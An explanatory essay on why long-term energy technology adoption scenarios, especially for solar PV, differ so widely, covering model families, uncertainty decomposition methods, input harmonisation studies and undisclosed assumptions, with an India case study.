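# Why technology-adoption forecasts differ so widely, and how to show their uncertainty

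## What a technology-adoption scenario model is

A technology-adoption scenario model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about policy, the economy and competing technologies into a year-by-year projection of how much of each technology people will install and use. Governments, grid operators, manufacturers and investors use the results to plan decades ahead. Solar photovoltaic power (solar PV, the panels that turn sunlight directly into electricity) is a useful example because modellers have projected it often and disagreed about it a great deal. They usually measure it by capacity, the most power the panels can deliver, in gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) or terawatts (TW, a thousand gigawatts).

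Modellers use similar methods for electric cars, heating systems and consumer goods, but most of the systematic evidence on how the methods behave concerns energy. Energy modelling teams submit scenarios to large shared databases, especially those behind the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Outsiders can then compare hundreds of scenarios on common terms. Collections of published outlooks allow similar comparisons on a smaller scale. In the *Global Energy Outlook 2026* from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, wind and solar supply 40 to 72 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050, depending on the scenario. Few other fields have comparable collections, so lessons from solar panels may not hold for, say, software.

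### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes the future a model produces if a stated set of assumptions holds. A forecast states what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability attached. Forecasts also rest on assumptions, but a forecaster vouches for them, whereas someone presenting a scenario need only state them.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, publishes both forecasts and scenarios. Its yearly *World Energy Outlook* (WEO) contains only scenarios. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, lists the main ones in the latest edition. The Current Policies Scenario counts only policies that governments have already written into law or brought into force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into effect. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050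 scenario starts from a target of 1.5°C of warming in 2100 and works back to what would have to happen to meet it. According to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), "None of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast".

The IEA publishes its forecast in a separate report, *Renewables 2026* (2026). Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, gives its central figure for solar as 3.6 TW of new panels between 2026 and 2031. That is 600 GW a year if the period covers six calendar years and 720 GW if it covers five. In the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the summary of the 2025 *Outlook*, yearly additions stall at about 540 GW until 2035 under current policies and reach about 650 GW under stated policies. These figures do not contradict one another, because only the forecast is a claim about what will happen.

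Scenarios are easily mistaken for forecasts. The trade site that reported the last two numbers, TaiyangNews, used the headline *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The article names the Current Policies Scenario, but someone who reads only the headline would think the agency had made a forecast, which it had not. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?*, an essay in a data newsletter, collects headlines from the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and others that answered yes based on the same scenario, and judges at least half of them plainly wrong. Specialists also leave out the conditions. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) opens by saying that solar generation "will quadruple by 2030", with no condition attached. A year later, the headline of Carbon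 Brief's *IEA* included the condition, saying that fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030 "unless 'stated policies' are abandoned".

In each case, a statement of the form "if A, then B" has been shortened to "B". The less plausible A is, the more harm this does, and for the 540 GW figure A is demanding. Yearly additions of solar rose tenfold between 2015 and 2024, and the scenario holds them flat for the decade after. Sustainability by Numbers considers this too pessimistic, but acknowledges the argument that China's installation rate must slow at some point and that the countries still speeding up may be too small to make up for it. The scenario's name also leaves out part of the condition. Besides unchanged laws, the IEA's modellers assume slow progress in overcoming obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance. So even someone who is certain that no government will pass another energy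 law has no particular reason to expect 540 GW.

### Inputs, parameters and structure

The inputs to a model like the IEA's fall into three kinds: policy, economic and population growth, and technical parameters.

Policy inputs include taxes, subsidies, bans and standards, which modellers have to interpret. For example, Japan's rules for new cars aim at about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km in 2030. The Current Policies Scenario keeps new cars at that figure afterwards, while in the Stated Policies Scenario consumption continues to fall, to about 3 litres in 2050. Economic and population growth drive the demand for energy. The IEA uses the same growth assumptions in every scenario of an edition, which makes the scenarios easy to compare but means that the gap between them does not reflect uncertainty about growth.

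Technical parameters describe what each technology costs to build and run, how long it takes to build, how long it lasts, and its learning rate, which is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative capacity. A parameter is a number that the modeller feeds in, and often nobody knows the right value. In *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) vary the lifetime of a solar panel between 25 and 35 years, and the growth rate of electricity demand by 20 per cent either side of its projected value.

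The structure of a model is the set of equations that connects these numbers. For example, a model may assume that the cost of solar falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative capacity doubles. The 20 per cent is a parameter value, but the assumption that cost depends on cumulative capacity, rather than on the calendar year or research spending, is part of the structure. Uncertainty about the values is parametric uncertainty, and a modeller can study it by changing the numbers and running the model again. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the equations describe the real system. Burton and colleagues note that researchers usually investigate it by comparing different models, and that such comparisons are difficult because the models differ in so many ways at once. Some modelling choices involve both parameters and structure. When modellers cap the amount of solar that the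 world can add in a year, the height of the cap is a parameter, but having a cap is a decision about structure.

### Three families of model

The same inputs lead to different results in different kinds of model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that electricity from gas costs 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, while electricity from solar costs 52 and then drops to 40. (These are levelized costs, the lifetime cost per unit of output, with future costs and output discounted.)

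**Cost-optimising models** compute the cheapest mix. The modeller specifies demand, costs and limits, and a solver searches for the building programme that does the following:

minimise Σₜ (cost of building and running the system in year t) / (1 + r)ᵗ

subject to supply meeting demand in every year, and to any limits on emissions or on yearly construction. Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs are marked down. In the example, with no other limits, the solver picks gas for every new plant while solar costs 52, and solar for every new plant once it costs 40. Real models contain many constraints that soften this switch, such as the need for power at night, but the tendency to jump remains, and modellers often add caps on growth to restrain it.

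Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, describes cost optimisation as the mainstream approach in large energy models, but argues that it is a poor description of behaviour because there is no evidence that firms or consumers jointly minimise the cost of a whole system. Its defenders can appeal to the standard economic result that, in a perfectly competitive market with full information, profit-seeking investors arrive at the same mix as a cost-minimising planner. Mercure rejects those assumptions. The objection has less force when a model is not meant to describe behaviour, such as when it is used to find the cheapest way to reach a climate target, which optimisation does directly.

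**Diffusion simulations** start from the present mix and calculate, step by step, how technologies gain and lose share. FTT:Power, the electricity model in a family called Future Technology Transformations, is a leading example, and in its current form covers 71 regions and 22 technologies for generating and storing electricity. Its central equation is the replicator equation, which ecologists know as the Lotka–Volterra equation and use for species competing for space. Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy*, set it out in this form:

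ΔSᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ (Aᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ − Aⱼᵢ Fⱼᵢ) Δt

Sᵢ is the market share of technology i, and ΔSᵢ is its change over a short time Δt. Fᵢⱼ is the fraction of investors who prefer i to j when they compare the two. Aᵢⱼ is the rate at which i can replace j, which depends on how long existing plants last and how fast industry can build new ones. When investors who own j come to replace it, their chance of considering i grows with i's share, because people mostly choose among things they see around them. Some fraction of those who consider i prefer it. The model subtracts the flow from i to j from the flow from j to i, then adds up the results over all rivals j to get the change in i's share. A technology with no share can never gain any, so modellers have to give it a small starting share where a country has none.

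The preference comes from a comparison of costs:

Fᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp((Cᵢ − Cⱼ) / σᵢⱼ))

C is the cost as investors see it, and σᵢⱼ measures how much investors differ in the costs they see. It equals √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), where σᵢ and σⱼ are the spreads for the two technologies. Mercure and colleagues put each spread at roughly a third of the technology's cost. With solar at 52 and gas at 50, about 48 per cent of investors prefer solar. With solar at 40, the figure rises only to about 62 per cent, whereas the solver would have moved every new plant to solar. If solar stays at 40 and A is 0.5 a year in both directions, solar gains about 1 percentage point in a year when it has a tenth of the market, nearly 3 points when it has half, and about 1 point when it has nine-tenths. Its share therefore follows an S-curve, a growth path that accelerates and then slows towards a ceiling.

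The rest of FTT:Power supplies the inputs to this equation. Costs fall as the world builds more of a technology, which raises its preference share and leads to more building. Taxes and subsidies change C, and regulations restrict the available choices. Modellers also add a correction to each cost so that the simulation starts at the recent historical pace. This correction implicitly accounts for whatever the cost data miss, including some policies. The user chooses a set of policies and the program simulates the outcome, without searching for the best set.

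Burton and colleagues acknowledge a structural weakness in FTT:Power. In the model, investors compare levelized costs, but investors in a liberalised electricity market arguably care about expected profit. Cautious investors may find wind and solar less attractive than the cost comparison implies, especially where long-term contracts are scarce. Some models represent profit explicitly, but they need so much computing that researchers mostly limit them to single countries or regions.

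**Growth curves** dispense with most of this. The analyst takes past adoption, fits a curve and extends it. The commonest choice is the logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(t − t₀)))

S is the share at time t, t₀ is the year in which it reaches one half, and α sets the speed. Multiplying S by a ceiling K, the level at which growth ends, gives an amount instead of a share. Mercure illustrates the fit with the replacement of horses by cars. The raw numbers of vehicles were growing exponentially, but the shares of horses and cars in the total follow logistic curves that cross around 1915. Plotting the logarithm of S/(1 − S) against time gives nearly straight lines with slope α.

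The Bass model, which is closely related to the logistic model, separates adoption that does not depend on others from imitation. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, gives it as dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF), where F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, p measures independent adoption, and q measures imitation. When p is zero, it becomes the logistic model.

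The replicator equation also reduces to the logistic when only two technologies compete, their costs stay fixed and A is the same in both directions. Then α equals A(F₁₂ − F₂₁), or about 0.115 a year in the example with solar at 40, and solar takes about 38 years to go from a tenth of the market to nine-tenths. The practical difference is that FTT:Power recalculates the speed of adoption from costs as the simulation proceeds, while curve fitting estimates it from past adoption, so a new subsidy or a sudden fall in cost doesn't change the fitted curve until it affects sales. Curve fitting needs no cost data and very few assumptions, but early data provide little information about the ceiling.

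### Median, percentile and interval

Whatever the family, modellers often run a model many times with different inputs, and then need a compact way to describe the results. Suppose eleven runs give these invented values for the world's solar capacity in 2050, in terawatts, from lowest to highest:

4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30, 60

The median is the middle value, 12, with five runs below it and five above. The mean is higher, about 17.5, because the one run at 60 pulls it up. If that run had produced 600, the mean would have risen to more than 66, but the median would have stayed at 12. This is one reason modellers with lopsided results tend to report medians.

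A percentile marks how far up the ordered list a value stands. There are ten steps from the lowest run to the highest, so each step is worth ten percentage points. The 10th percentile is 6 TW, the 50th is the median, and the 90th is 30 TW. An interval is the range between two percentiles. The 10th-to-90th percentile interval, or central 80 per cent interval, runs from 6 to 30 TW and leaves out the lowest and highest runs. Published studies often use the 5th and 95th percentiles, which give a wider range. Such an interval describes the runs. Whether there is an 80 per cent chance that actual capacity in 2050 falls between 6 and 30 TW depends on how the modellers chose their inputs and how good the equations are.

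## How far the forecasts differ and where the differences come from

### A hundredfold range for solar

Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, collected 1,550 scenarios for solar power worldwide. The highest figure for installed capacity in 2050 is around a hundred times the lowest. Eker, in *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty*, a commentary on the study, reports that annual energy ranges from almost nothing to 300 exajoules. If all of that were electricity, 300 exajoules would be about 83,000 terawatt-hours, more than twice the world's current annual generation.

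Eker also ran the range of forecasts through a climate simulator, leaving other policies unchanged. The most optimistic path lowered cumulative global emissions by up to 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, or roughly three years' worth at today's rate. The range is wide enough to decide whether a panel manufacturer survives, but its effect on the climate is more modest.

Of the 1,550 scenarios, 1,360 come from the IPCC's databases. Most of these were produced by integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate in one system of equations. The other 190 come from journal articles and from reports by companies, consultancies and agencies. On average, these 190 have 4.5 times as much solar capacity in 2030 as the IPCC scenarios and 3.7 times as much in 2050, according to pv magazine's *Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios* (2021). These gaps are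 far smaller than the hundredfold spread across all the scenarios, so most of that spread must lie within the two groups.

The IPCC scenarios also assume higher capital costs for solar. Jaxa-Rozen told pv magazine that their designers had focused somewhat more on the type and ambition of climate policy than on technology, and that modelling solar and its grid connection in detail was fairly new to them.

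Some of the spread comes from when the scenarios were published. In a preliminary analysis of 866 scenarios, *Solar futures* (Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2020) found that publication date had a predominant influence on how much solar they projected, and that those from the first half of the 2010s projected considerably less. The cost of solar electricity had fallen by four-fifths since 2009, so a modeller writing in 2011 used prices that were out of date by 2019. When scenarios from both years appear in one chart, part of their difference in 2050 comes from the different prices they started from.

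Forecasts still vary widely in newer collections of more similar studies. A 2026 review covered 60 studies of energy systems that get at least 95 per cent of their electricity from renewables, and left out any study that ignored heat or transport. Solar's share of electricity in 2050 ranges from 5 to 98 per cent across these studies, as the German solar research institute ISFH reports in *Systematic Underestimation*. Geography explains part of this range, because some studies cover single regions and a region with plenty of hydropower needs less solar. But the reviewers also found large differences between studies of comparable sites.

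### Which features go with high projections

Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte wanted to know whether they could predict a scenario's solar growth from general facts about it, without looking at its costs. They tagged each scenario with the type of organisation behind it, the climate and technology policies it included, the kind of model, the sectors the model covered and its time horizon. They also created two tags of their own, an archetype from an algorithm that grouped scenarios with similar energy futures and a "text perspective" from software that picked out recurring topics in the publications.

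They then trained a program to predict which fifth of the solar-growth ranking each scenario fell in. The program combines many decision trees, each of which sorts scenarios by a series of questions about their tags. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. In the full collection, the policy tags and the archetype mattered most to the predictions. Among the 190 scenarios from outside the IPCC, the type of organisation and the model's boundaries mattered most.

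European organisations projected faster growth than Asian and North American ones, and companies usually projected faster growth than other authors. Simple analytical methods produced faster growth projections than optimisation or simulation models.

The evidence doesn't quite support Eker's conclusion that who made a scenario, and when and how, matters more than the science inside it. Only 116 of the scenarios came with cost data, so costs were not among the tags, and a tag can predict growth because it is correlated with something that wasn't measured. If solar companies assume cheap panels, for instance, the tag "solar company" will predict high growth even though the assumed price is the cause. Eker acknowledges the missing costs, and also that IPCC scenarios dominate the collection and come from a narrow set of organisations.

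### Variance shares

A classifier can tell an analyst which labels go with high projections, but not how much of the spread each label accounts for. For that, analysts use the variance share, also known as the first-order Sobol index. The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. The share belonging to a factor X is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the output, such as solar generation in 2050, and X is a factor, such as which model produced it. E[Y | X] is the average of Y over the runs with the same X. The share is large if these averages differ widely compared with the overall spread of Y.

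Suppose two models each run a lax and a strict climate target and give these invented figures:

| | Lax target | Strict target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Average | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The squared distances of the four results from their mean of 30 are 400, 100, 0 and 900, so their variance is 350. The two model averages, 15 and 45, are each 15 away from the mean, so their variance is 225, and the model accounts for 64 per cent of the total variance. The two target averages, 20 and 40, have a variance of 100, so the target accounts for 29 per cent.

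The remaining 7 per cent is the interaction between the two. A stricter target adds 10 units in model 1 and 30 in model 2, so no single "effect of the target" fits both rows. (People who study the inputs of one model often use a total share as well, which adds a factor's interactions to its own effect.)

Variance shares are easy to over-interpret, partly because they depend on the scale used. In the table, both models double their output under the strict target, so an analyst who used logarithms, and therefore compared ratios, would find no interaction between model and target. That analyst would attribute about 72 per cent of the variance to the model and 28 per cent to the target.

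Variance shares also depend on the other scenarios in the collection. If model 2 gave 12 and 24 instead of 30 and 60, with model 1 and the two targets unchanged, the share due to the choice of model would drop from 64 per cent to 7, and the share due to the target would rise to 92. A variance share describes a particular set of scenarios, and it applies to the real world only as far as that set covers the real possibilities.

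### Climate target or model

In 2023 a team led by Mark Dekker at PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, did this calculation for the scenarios behind the IPCC's latest full report. PBL's *The importance of understanding differences in climate policy scenario outcomes* summarises the work for non-specialists. The team divided the spread among three drivers: the level of warming a scenario leads to, the model that produced it, and all other assumptions. The third driver covers the differences that remain between scenarios with the same model and warming category.

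Two models supplied 49 per cent of the 1,152 scenarios that the team kept, so a simple calculation would mostly have described those two. Some models had also run many scenarios with strict targets and others mainly scenarios with lax ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the target.

To correct for this, the team drew 3,000 scenarios at random, allowing repeats, from each pairing of the nine models with seven warming categories, so that every pairing counted equally. The team repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

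Resampling can't create information, though. One pairing contained a single scenario, which the procedure copied 3,000 times, and two others were empty. The interaction between model and target averaged 16 per cent of the variance in 2050, and the team assigned half of it to each. In the invented table, that rule would change 64 and 29 per cent to 68 and 32.

Total emissions and the use of coal without carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and burying it) vary with the climate target. This use of coal disappears from practically every scenario that has a good chance of staying below 2°C. Total renewable electricity also varies with the target, but only up to 2050.

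For most individual technologies, the forecast depends more on the choice of model than on the warming target. This is true of solar after 2030, and of nuclear power, hydropower and biomass as early as 2030. Wind is a partial exception, because the target still matters most in 2030. So if two modelling teams aim for the same warming limit, their mid-century totals for renewables will probably be closer than their figures for solar, because one team can replace solar with wind or nuclear.

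Other assumptions were rarely the main source of the spread, but Dekker's team did not take this as proof that they are unimportant. Most of the scenarios use the same middle-of-the-road storyline for population and economic growth, and assumptions that hardly vary between scenarios can't explain much of the difference in their results.

*Climate ambition, background scenario or the model?* (Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green, 2024) provides a useful check because it uses a different collection of runs and a different method. Its 126 runs come from a single project in which six modelling teams worked through five storylines about population, the economy and energy demand. The storylines are therefore nearly equally represented, whereas more than 90 per cent of the runs in the larger database use the middle one.

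Their method is the Shapley–Owen decomposition. It starts from R², the fraction of the variance that a regression explains. The researchers regress an output on every possible combination of the factors and record how much R² rises each time they add a given factor. They then average that rise over all the orders in which they could have added the factors. With two factors, the model's share is:

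R²(model) / 2 + [R²(model, target) − R²(target)] / 2

In the invented table, the model alone explains 64 per cent of the variance, the target alone 29 per cent, and the two together 93 per cent. The model's Shapley–Owen share is the average of what it explains when added first (64) and when added second (93 − 29 = 64), so it is also 64 per cent. The two methods treat the last 7 per cent differently. Al Khourdajie and colleagues leave it visible as an unexplained remainder, because it shows that particular combinations of model and target behave unlike the rest. With more complicated data, how much a factor explains depends on the order in which factors are added, and the averaging becomes useful.

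Their results largely match those of Dekker's team where the two overlap. Emissions and the use of fossil fuels without carbon capture vary with climate ambition, while wind, solar and hydropower vary mainly with the model. The clearest difference is that the storylines explain more of the spread in total energy supply than any other factor, especially late in the century, as one would expect from a collection in which the storylines actually vary.

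For nuclear power and hydrogen, a large part of the difference between forecasts remains unexplained, because a few models project heavy use of them but only in some storylines. Al Khourdajie and colleagues consider advice to policymakers least reliable for technologies like these.

### What "due to the model" covers

Dekker's team attributes most of the spread in solar to the model, but their method can't show whether the equations are responsible. Each modelling team brings its own equations, costs, learning rates, resource estimates and limits on growth. Comparing finished scenarios shows only the combined effect of these, so parametric and structural uncertainty are counted together. PBL names different assumptions about falling costs as one reason for the spread, and Al Khourdajie and colleagues also suspect costs, technical progress and regional potential. Those are largely parameters,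 which better data could in principle settle.

*Planning for climate neutrality in the Nordic power sector* (Fejzic, Usher and colleagues, 2026) compares results from eight models of the power sector in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Each model has its own inputs. In nearly all the results, wind power, mostly on land, is the backbone of the system by 2050. Results for nuclear power, carbon capture and emissions vary widely.

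One of the models contains no carbon capture, and its carbon price rises to infinity in 2050, so it builds renewables and storage on a huge scale. Another has a carbon budget of about minus 80 million tonnes across the European countries it covers, which requires plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These assumptions guaranteed that their projections for carbon capture would differ. A missing technology can be treated as a parameter (a limit of zero) or as part of the model's structure, and the choice is largely a matter of taste.

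The label also hides changes in the models. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, regularly publishes climate scenarios from the same three integrated assessment models. In *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, Pui, Werner and colleagues (2026) followed 254 variables through four releases. For each model and scenario, they measured how much projections changed from one release to the next, then compared those changes with the differences between scenarios and between models.

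After removing differences in starting values, they found that changes between releases exceeded the differences between scenarios for 85 per cent of variables over five years and for nearly half by 2050. These changes also exceeded the differences between models for about half the variables over five years and a third by 2050. The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the 2050 figures, because climate policies have little time to make the scenarios differ by 2025.

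Even the starting values differed between the four releases, with steel production in 2020 put at about 1.7 billion tonnes in the earliest, nearly 2 billion in the third, and less again in the fourth. Dekker's team grouped all versions of a model under one name, so revisions like these would appear in its results mainly as "other assumptions".

Some models also share a common origin. For a 2019 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Using Integrated Assessment Models to Achieve the Paris Climate Target*, Sognnæs used model documentation to draw a family tree of the 14 most influential models in an earlier IPCC report. The models formed three branches, and the largest supplied about half of the scenarios. If two models inherit the same equations, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Dekker's team gave every model equal weight, which prevents the busiest modelling teams from dominating but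 does not correct for shared origins. At least three of the nine models in that analysis, MESSAGE, REMIND and WITCH, belong to the largest branch.

### Giving the models the same inputs

Modellers can separate the effects of parameters from those of model structure, meaning the equations, by harmonising inputs. They first run each model with its own inputs, so the results differ because of both parameters and structure. Then they run all the models again with the same costs, demand and fuel prices. The remaining spread comes from structure, or from inputs they failed to align.

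Forecasts should still differ somewhat even when their inputs are perfectly aligned, since the earlier cost-optimising and diffusion examples gave different mixes from the same gas and solar prices.

In *The Role of Input Assumptions and Model Structures*, researchers from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the Electric Power Research Institute and the US Energy Information Administration compared three models of the US electricity system, assuming no new policies. With each model's own inputs, wind and solar supplied between 18 and 43 per cent of electricity in 2050. With shared assumptions about technology costs and market conditions, the range was 24 to 41 per cent. The spread therefore shrank from 25 percentage points to 17, so about two-thirds of it remained, or nearer half if measured as variance. Three models are too few to show precisely how much of the spread came from model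 structure, but structure clearly mattered a good deal.

A newer American exercise at first seems to point the other way. *Harmonizing energy models for better climate policy* (Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams gave their power-system models the same numerical inputs, including a 72 per cent rise in electricity demand between 2027 and 2050. The models produced similar results. In all four, for example, a charge of 50 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide above the net-zero limit reduced emissions by 2030, but emissions then slowly rose again as gas plants met growing demand.

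I think the two findings are compatible because the 2025 teams compared similar models. All four models plan which power plants to build at the lowest cost, and the teams prepared their data with a common tool. They also adjusted how the models ran. *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison* reports that one model usually plans a single period at a time, while another usually looks ahead over the whole horizon.

 

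The teams then changed these settings while holding the numbers fixed. Total cost barely changed whether investors could see the whole period or only the next five years, or whether plants retired when they became unprofitable or at a set age. Emissions and the mix of technologies did change. Under current policies, retiring plants on economic grounds closed about half of the coal plants, but within a decade or so it also closed many nuclear plants, and fossil fuels filled part of the gap. In these tests, model structure hardly mattered for total cost, but it did matter for forecasting the spread of a particular technology.

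Aligning inputs is also difficult because models do not all have the same inputs. According to *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison* (2024), the technical account of that project, one model sets the power and duration of its batteries separately, while in another the user must enter each duration as a different technology. In *How structural differences influence cross-model consistency*, Cohen, Iyer and colleagues (2021) aligned two American models to four different degrees across six scenarios. The same degree of alignment brought the models' results close together in some scenarios but not in others. Structure and inputs therefore interact, just as model and target do in the invented table, so no single percentage for "structure" applies in every case.

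Comparisons beyond electricity have the same problems. Giarola, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the harmonisation of global integrated assessment models*, aligned six global models, first on population and economic growth, then on technology costs, and finally on current policies. The range of projected emissions in 2030 narrowed from 37–47.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 36.8–39 billion. This is a large reduction, but 2030 was less than a decade away, and total emissions are among the outputs on which models agree most easily.

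The models still disagreed on electric transport, with electrification increasing in GCAM and MUSE but decreasing in TIAM. Giarola and colleagues suggested that the cause might be a rise in the price of electricity or limits on how fast particular technologies can grow, but they could not tell without further tests. Dekker's team found that the choice of model accounts for most of the variation in transport's electricity use, particularly late in the century. In several models, electric vehicles become cheap enough to catch on without a strict climate target, so the target accounts for less of the variation.

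One of the six models, E3ME, could not use the shared technology costs because it calculates costs itself. A number that is a parameter in one model can be a result in another, so whether uncertainty counts as parametric or structural depends partly on which models an analyst compares.

Sognnæs's thesis keeps one model structure, FTT:Power, and varies its parameters. She ran the model many times, drawing investors' discount rates, construction times, plant lifetimes, learning rates and a scaling factor at random from about 50 per cent below to 50 per cent above their defaults. The results were highly sensitive to the scaling factor, and nobody has a good way of knowing its correct value.

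A scaling factor can change a forecast by decades. In the earlier example, solar took about 38 years to climb from a tenth of the market to nine-tenths. If a scaling factor halves the replacement rate A, the climb takes about 76 years, and if it raises A by half, the climb takes about 25.

FTT's designers see its use of diffusion theory to calculate the pace of adoption as a distinctive strength. Sognnæs concludes that the theory alone does not make the predictions reliable, and that diffusion and optimising models depend on similar unknowns about the future pace of technological change. Modellers have to choose a cap on yearly growth in an optimising model and a scaling factor in a diffusion model. Sognnæs's ranges of 50 per cent either way were also a choice, and a narrower range for the scaling factor would have reduced its influence.

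## Assumptions that are not disclosed

Analysts had long thought that solar projections differ mainly because of their cost assumptions, as Eker notes. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte couldn't test this because 1,434 of the 1,550 solar scenarios lacked cost data. With that data, they could have added each scenario's assumed cost to its tags and checked whether policy and type of organisation still predicted growth once cost was accounted for. The higher capital costs in the IPCC scenarios fit the belief, but they don't show how much of the spread is due to costs.

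Analysing only the 116 scenarios with cost data would have been a poor substitute, because the sample would have been small and possibly unrepresentative. Teams that publish their costs may differ in other ways from teams that don't.

### What counts as disclosure

Modellers disclose an assumption when an outsider can find its value, unit and definition, and can rerun the model with a different value. The last condition is demanding, but without it a reader can't tell how much the forecast depends on the assumption. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the American government's energy statistics agency, defines transparency more broadly, as documentation, code and data that other modellers can find and readily understand (DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024, *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration*). Readers differ in what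 they readily understand, so the narrower definition is easier to apply.

Disclosure can fail in four ways, and the simplest is that nobody publishes the value. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *ML-IAM v1.0* when they tried to train a fast statistical stand-in for integrated assessment models on the database behind the IPCC's latest full report. The database holds 3,131 scenarios from more than 95 model families (a family is all the versions of one model). The team chose 42 inputs and 9 outputs, then dropped any record that filled in fewer than 20 of these 51 variables, which left only 15 families. Of the 42 inputs, 37 are the costs, efficiencies and lifetimes of power plants, so a record without them could fill in at most 14 variables and would be dropped.

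The count somewhat overstates the problem, because a team may publish its costs in a manual or a journal appendix. But people who compare hundreds of scenarios work from the database, so a number in an appendix is nearly as hard for them to use as an unpublished one.

Sometimes teams publish a value without its definition. The same database does not mark which variables are inputs and which are results, so Shin and colleagues asked specialists to sort all 1,624 of them. It also does not give each model's base year, the year when observed data stop and the projection begins. The researchers looked up the base years in model documentation and assumed 2020 where they found none.

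A cost estimate can mislead if it doesn't state whether future costs are discounted. An expert group of India's Planning Commission put the cost of low-carbon policies at 62 billion dollars a year in lost output, in 2007 prices. Discounted at 10 per cent, the same loss is about 26 billion dollars, according to Dubash, Khosla and colleagues in *Informing India's Energy and Climate Debate* (2015). Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistook one for the other would be wrong by a factor of more than two.

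An assumption can also be built into a model's structure, where a list of parameters won't show it. Every cost-optimising model has to stop in some year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solar farm costs 1,000, lasts 30 years and opens at the start of 2046, in a model that runs to the end of 2050. The simplest formulation counts the whole 1,000 against five years of output. A common correction subtracts the farm's remaining value at the end, so that, without discounting, the model counts only five-thirtieths of the cost, about 167. A gas turbine is cheap to build and expensive to run, so this choice affects it much less. The simple version therefore tilts late investment towards gas, even if every published cost is accurate. Corrections reduce this distortion but do not remove it. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of national and international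 modelling studies, reports that the simple version is not uncommon and that energy modellers rarely discuss what their choice of final year implies.

Finally, a scenario's label can hide assumptions. Names such as "reference" or "strong policy" describe only the scenario's policies, so readers easily forget that the team also had to make assumptions about growth, industry and cities. This omission is the hardest to notice because the label gives no sign that anything is missing.

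### India

India is an unusually good example of all this because so much about its future economy is still undecided. Its growth has relied more on services than on factories, and its cities have grown slowly for a country at its income level. Modellers looking ahead to 2050 have to decide whether these trends will continue. Three reviews of their work use different sets of scenarios, but they are not independent of one another, because Navroz Dubash, a specialist in Indian climate policy, co-wrote all three.

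More than half of the seven studies in the 2015 review gave no comprehensive figures for final energy demand, the energy that reaches users. In the reference scenarios, coal supplied between 56 and 90 per cent of India's electricity in 2030, compared with 70 per cent in 2012. Dubash and colleagues could only suggest that this range probably came from different assumptions about how efficiently and how often coal plants would run. The studies that did break down demand implied a sharp slowdown in the growth of energy use in buildings, but did not explain it.

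In *India's energy and emissions future*, Dubash, Khosla and colleagues (2018) reviewed fifteen scenarios from seven studies and worked out the unstated assumptions for themselves. The scenarios put India's carbon dioxide emissions from energy in 2030 at 9 to 169 per cent above the 2012 level, so the highest emissions were about two and a half times the lowest. Economic growth explains only a small part of this range. The studies assumed average growth of between 6.5 and 8 per cent a year, and over 18 years the faster rate produces an economy about 29 per cent larger than the slower rate does.

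Most of the remaining difference came from policy assumptions, which varied even among scenarios that all counted as "reference" cases. Scenarios based on policies from before 2015 put emissions 129 to 169 per cent above the 2012 level, while those that included the 2015 policies put them 91 to 151 per cent above it. The top of the second range came from one scenario, whose modellers assumed that India would fully meet a government target for producing more coal. Without that scenario, the range was 91 to 98 per cent. The label "reference" therefore covered different assumptions about both the date of the policies and how fully the government would carry them out.

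The narrow range is less impressive than it looks, since it includes at most three scenarios. Leaving out the fourth was also a judgement, although Dubash and colleagues give reasons for it. For example, a draft government plan estimated that India needed 44 GW of new coal plants up to 2026–27, when 50 GW were already under construction.

The most recent of the three reviews looks further ahead, and growth matters a great deal over that longer period. Spencer and Dubash (2022), in *Scenarios for different ‘Future Indias’*, examined more than 40 scenarios to 2050 from seven models in one international project and grouped them by the strictness of climate policy. In several cases, emissions differed by an order of magnitude among scenarios of apparently similar strictness.

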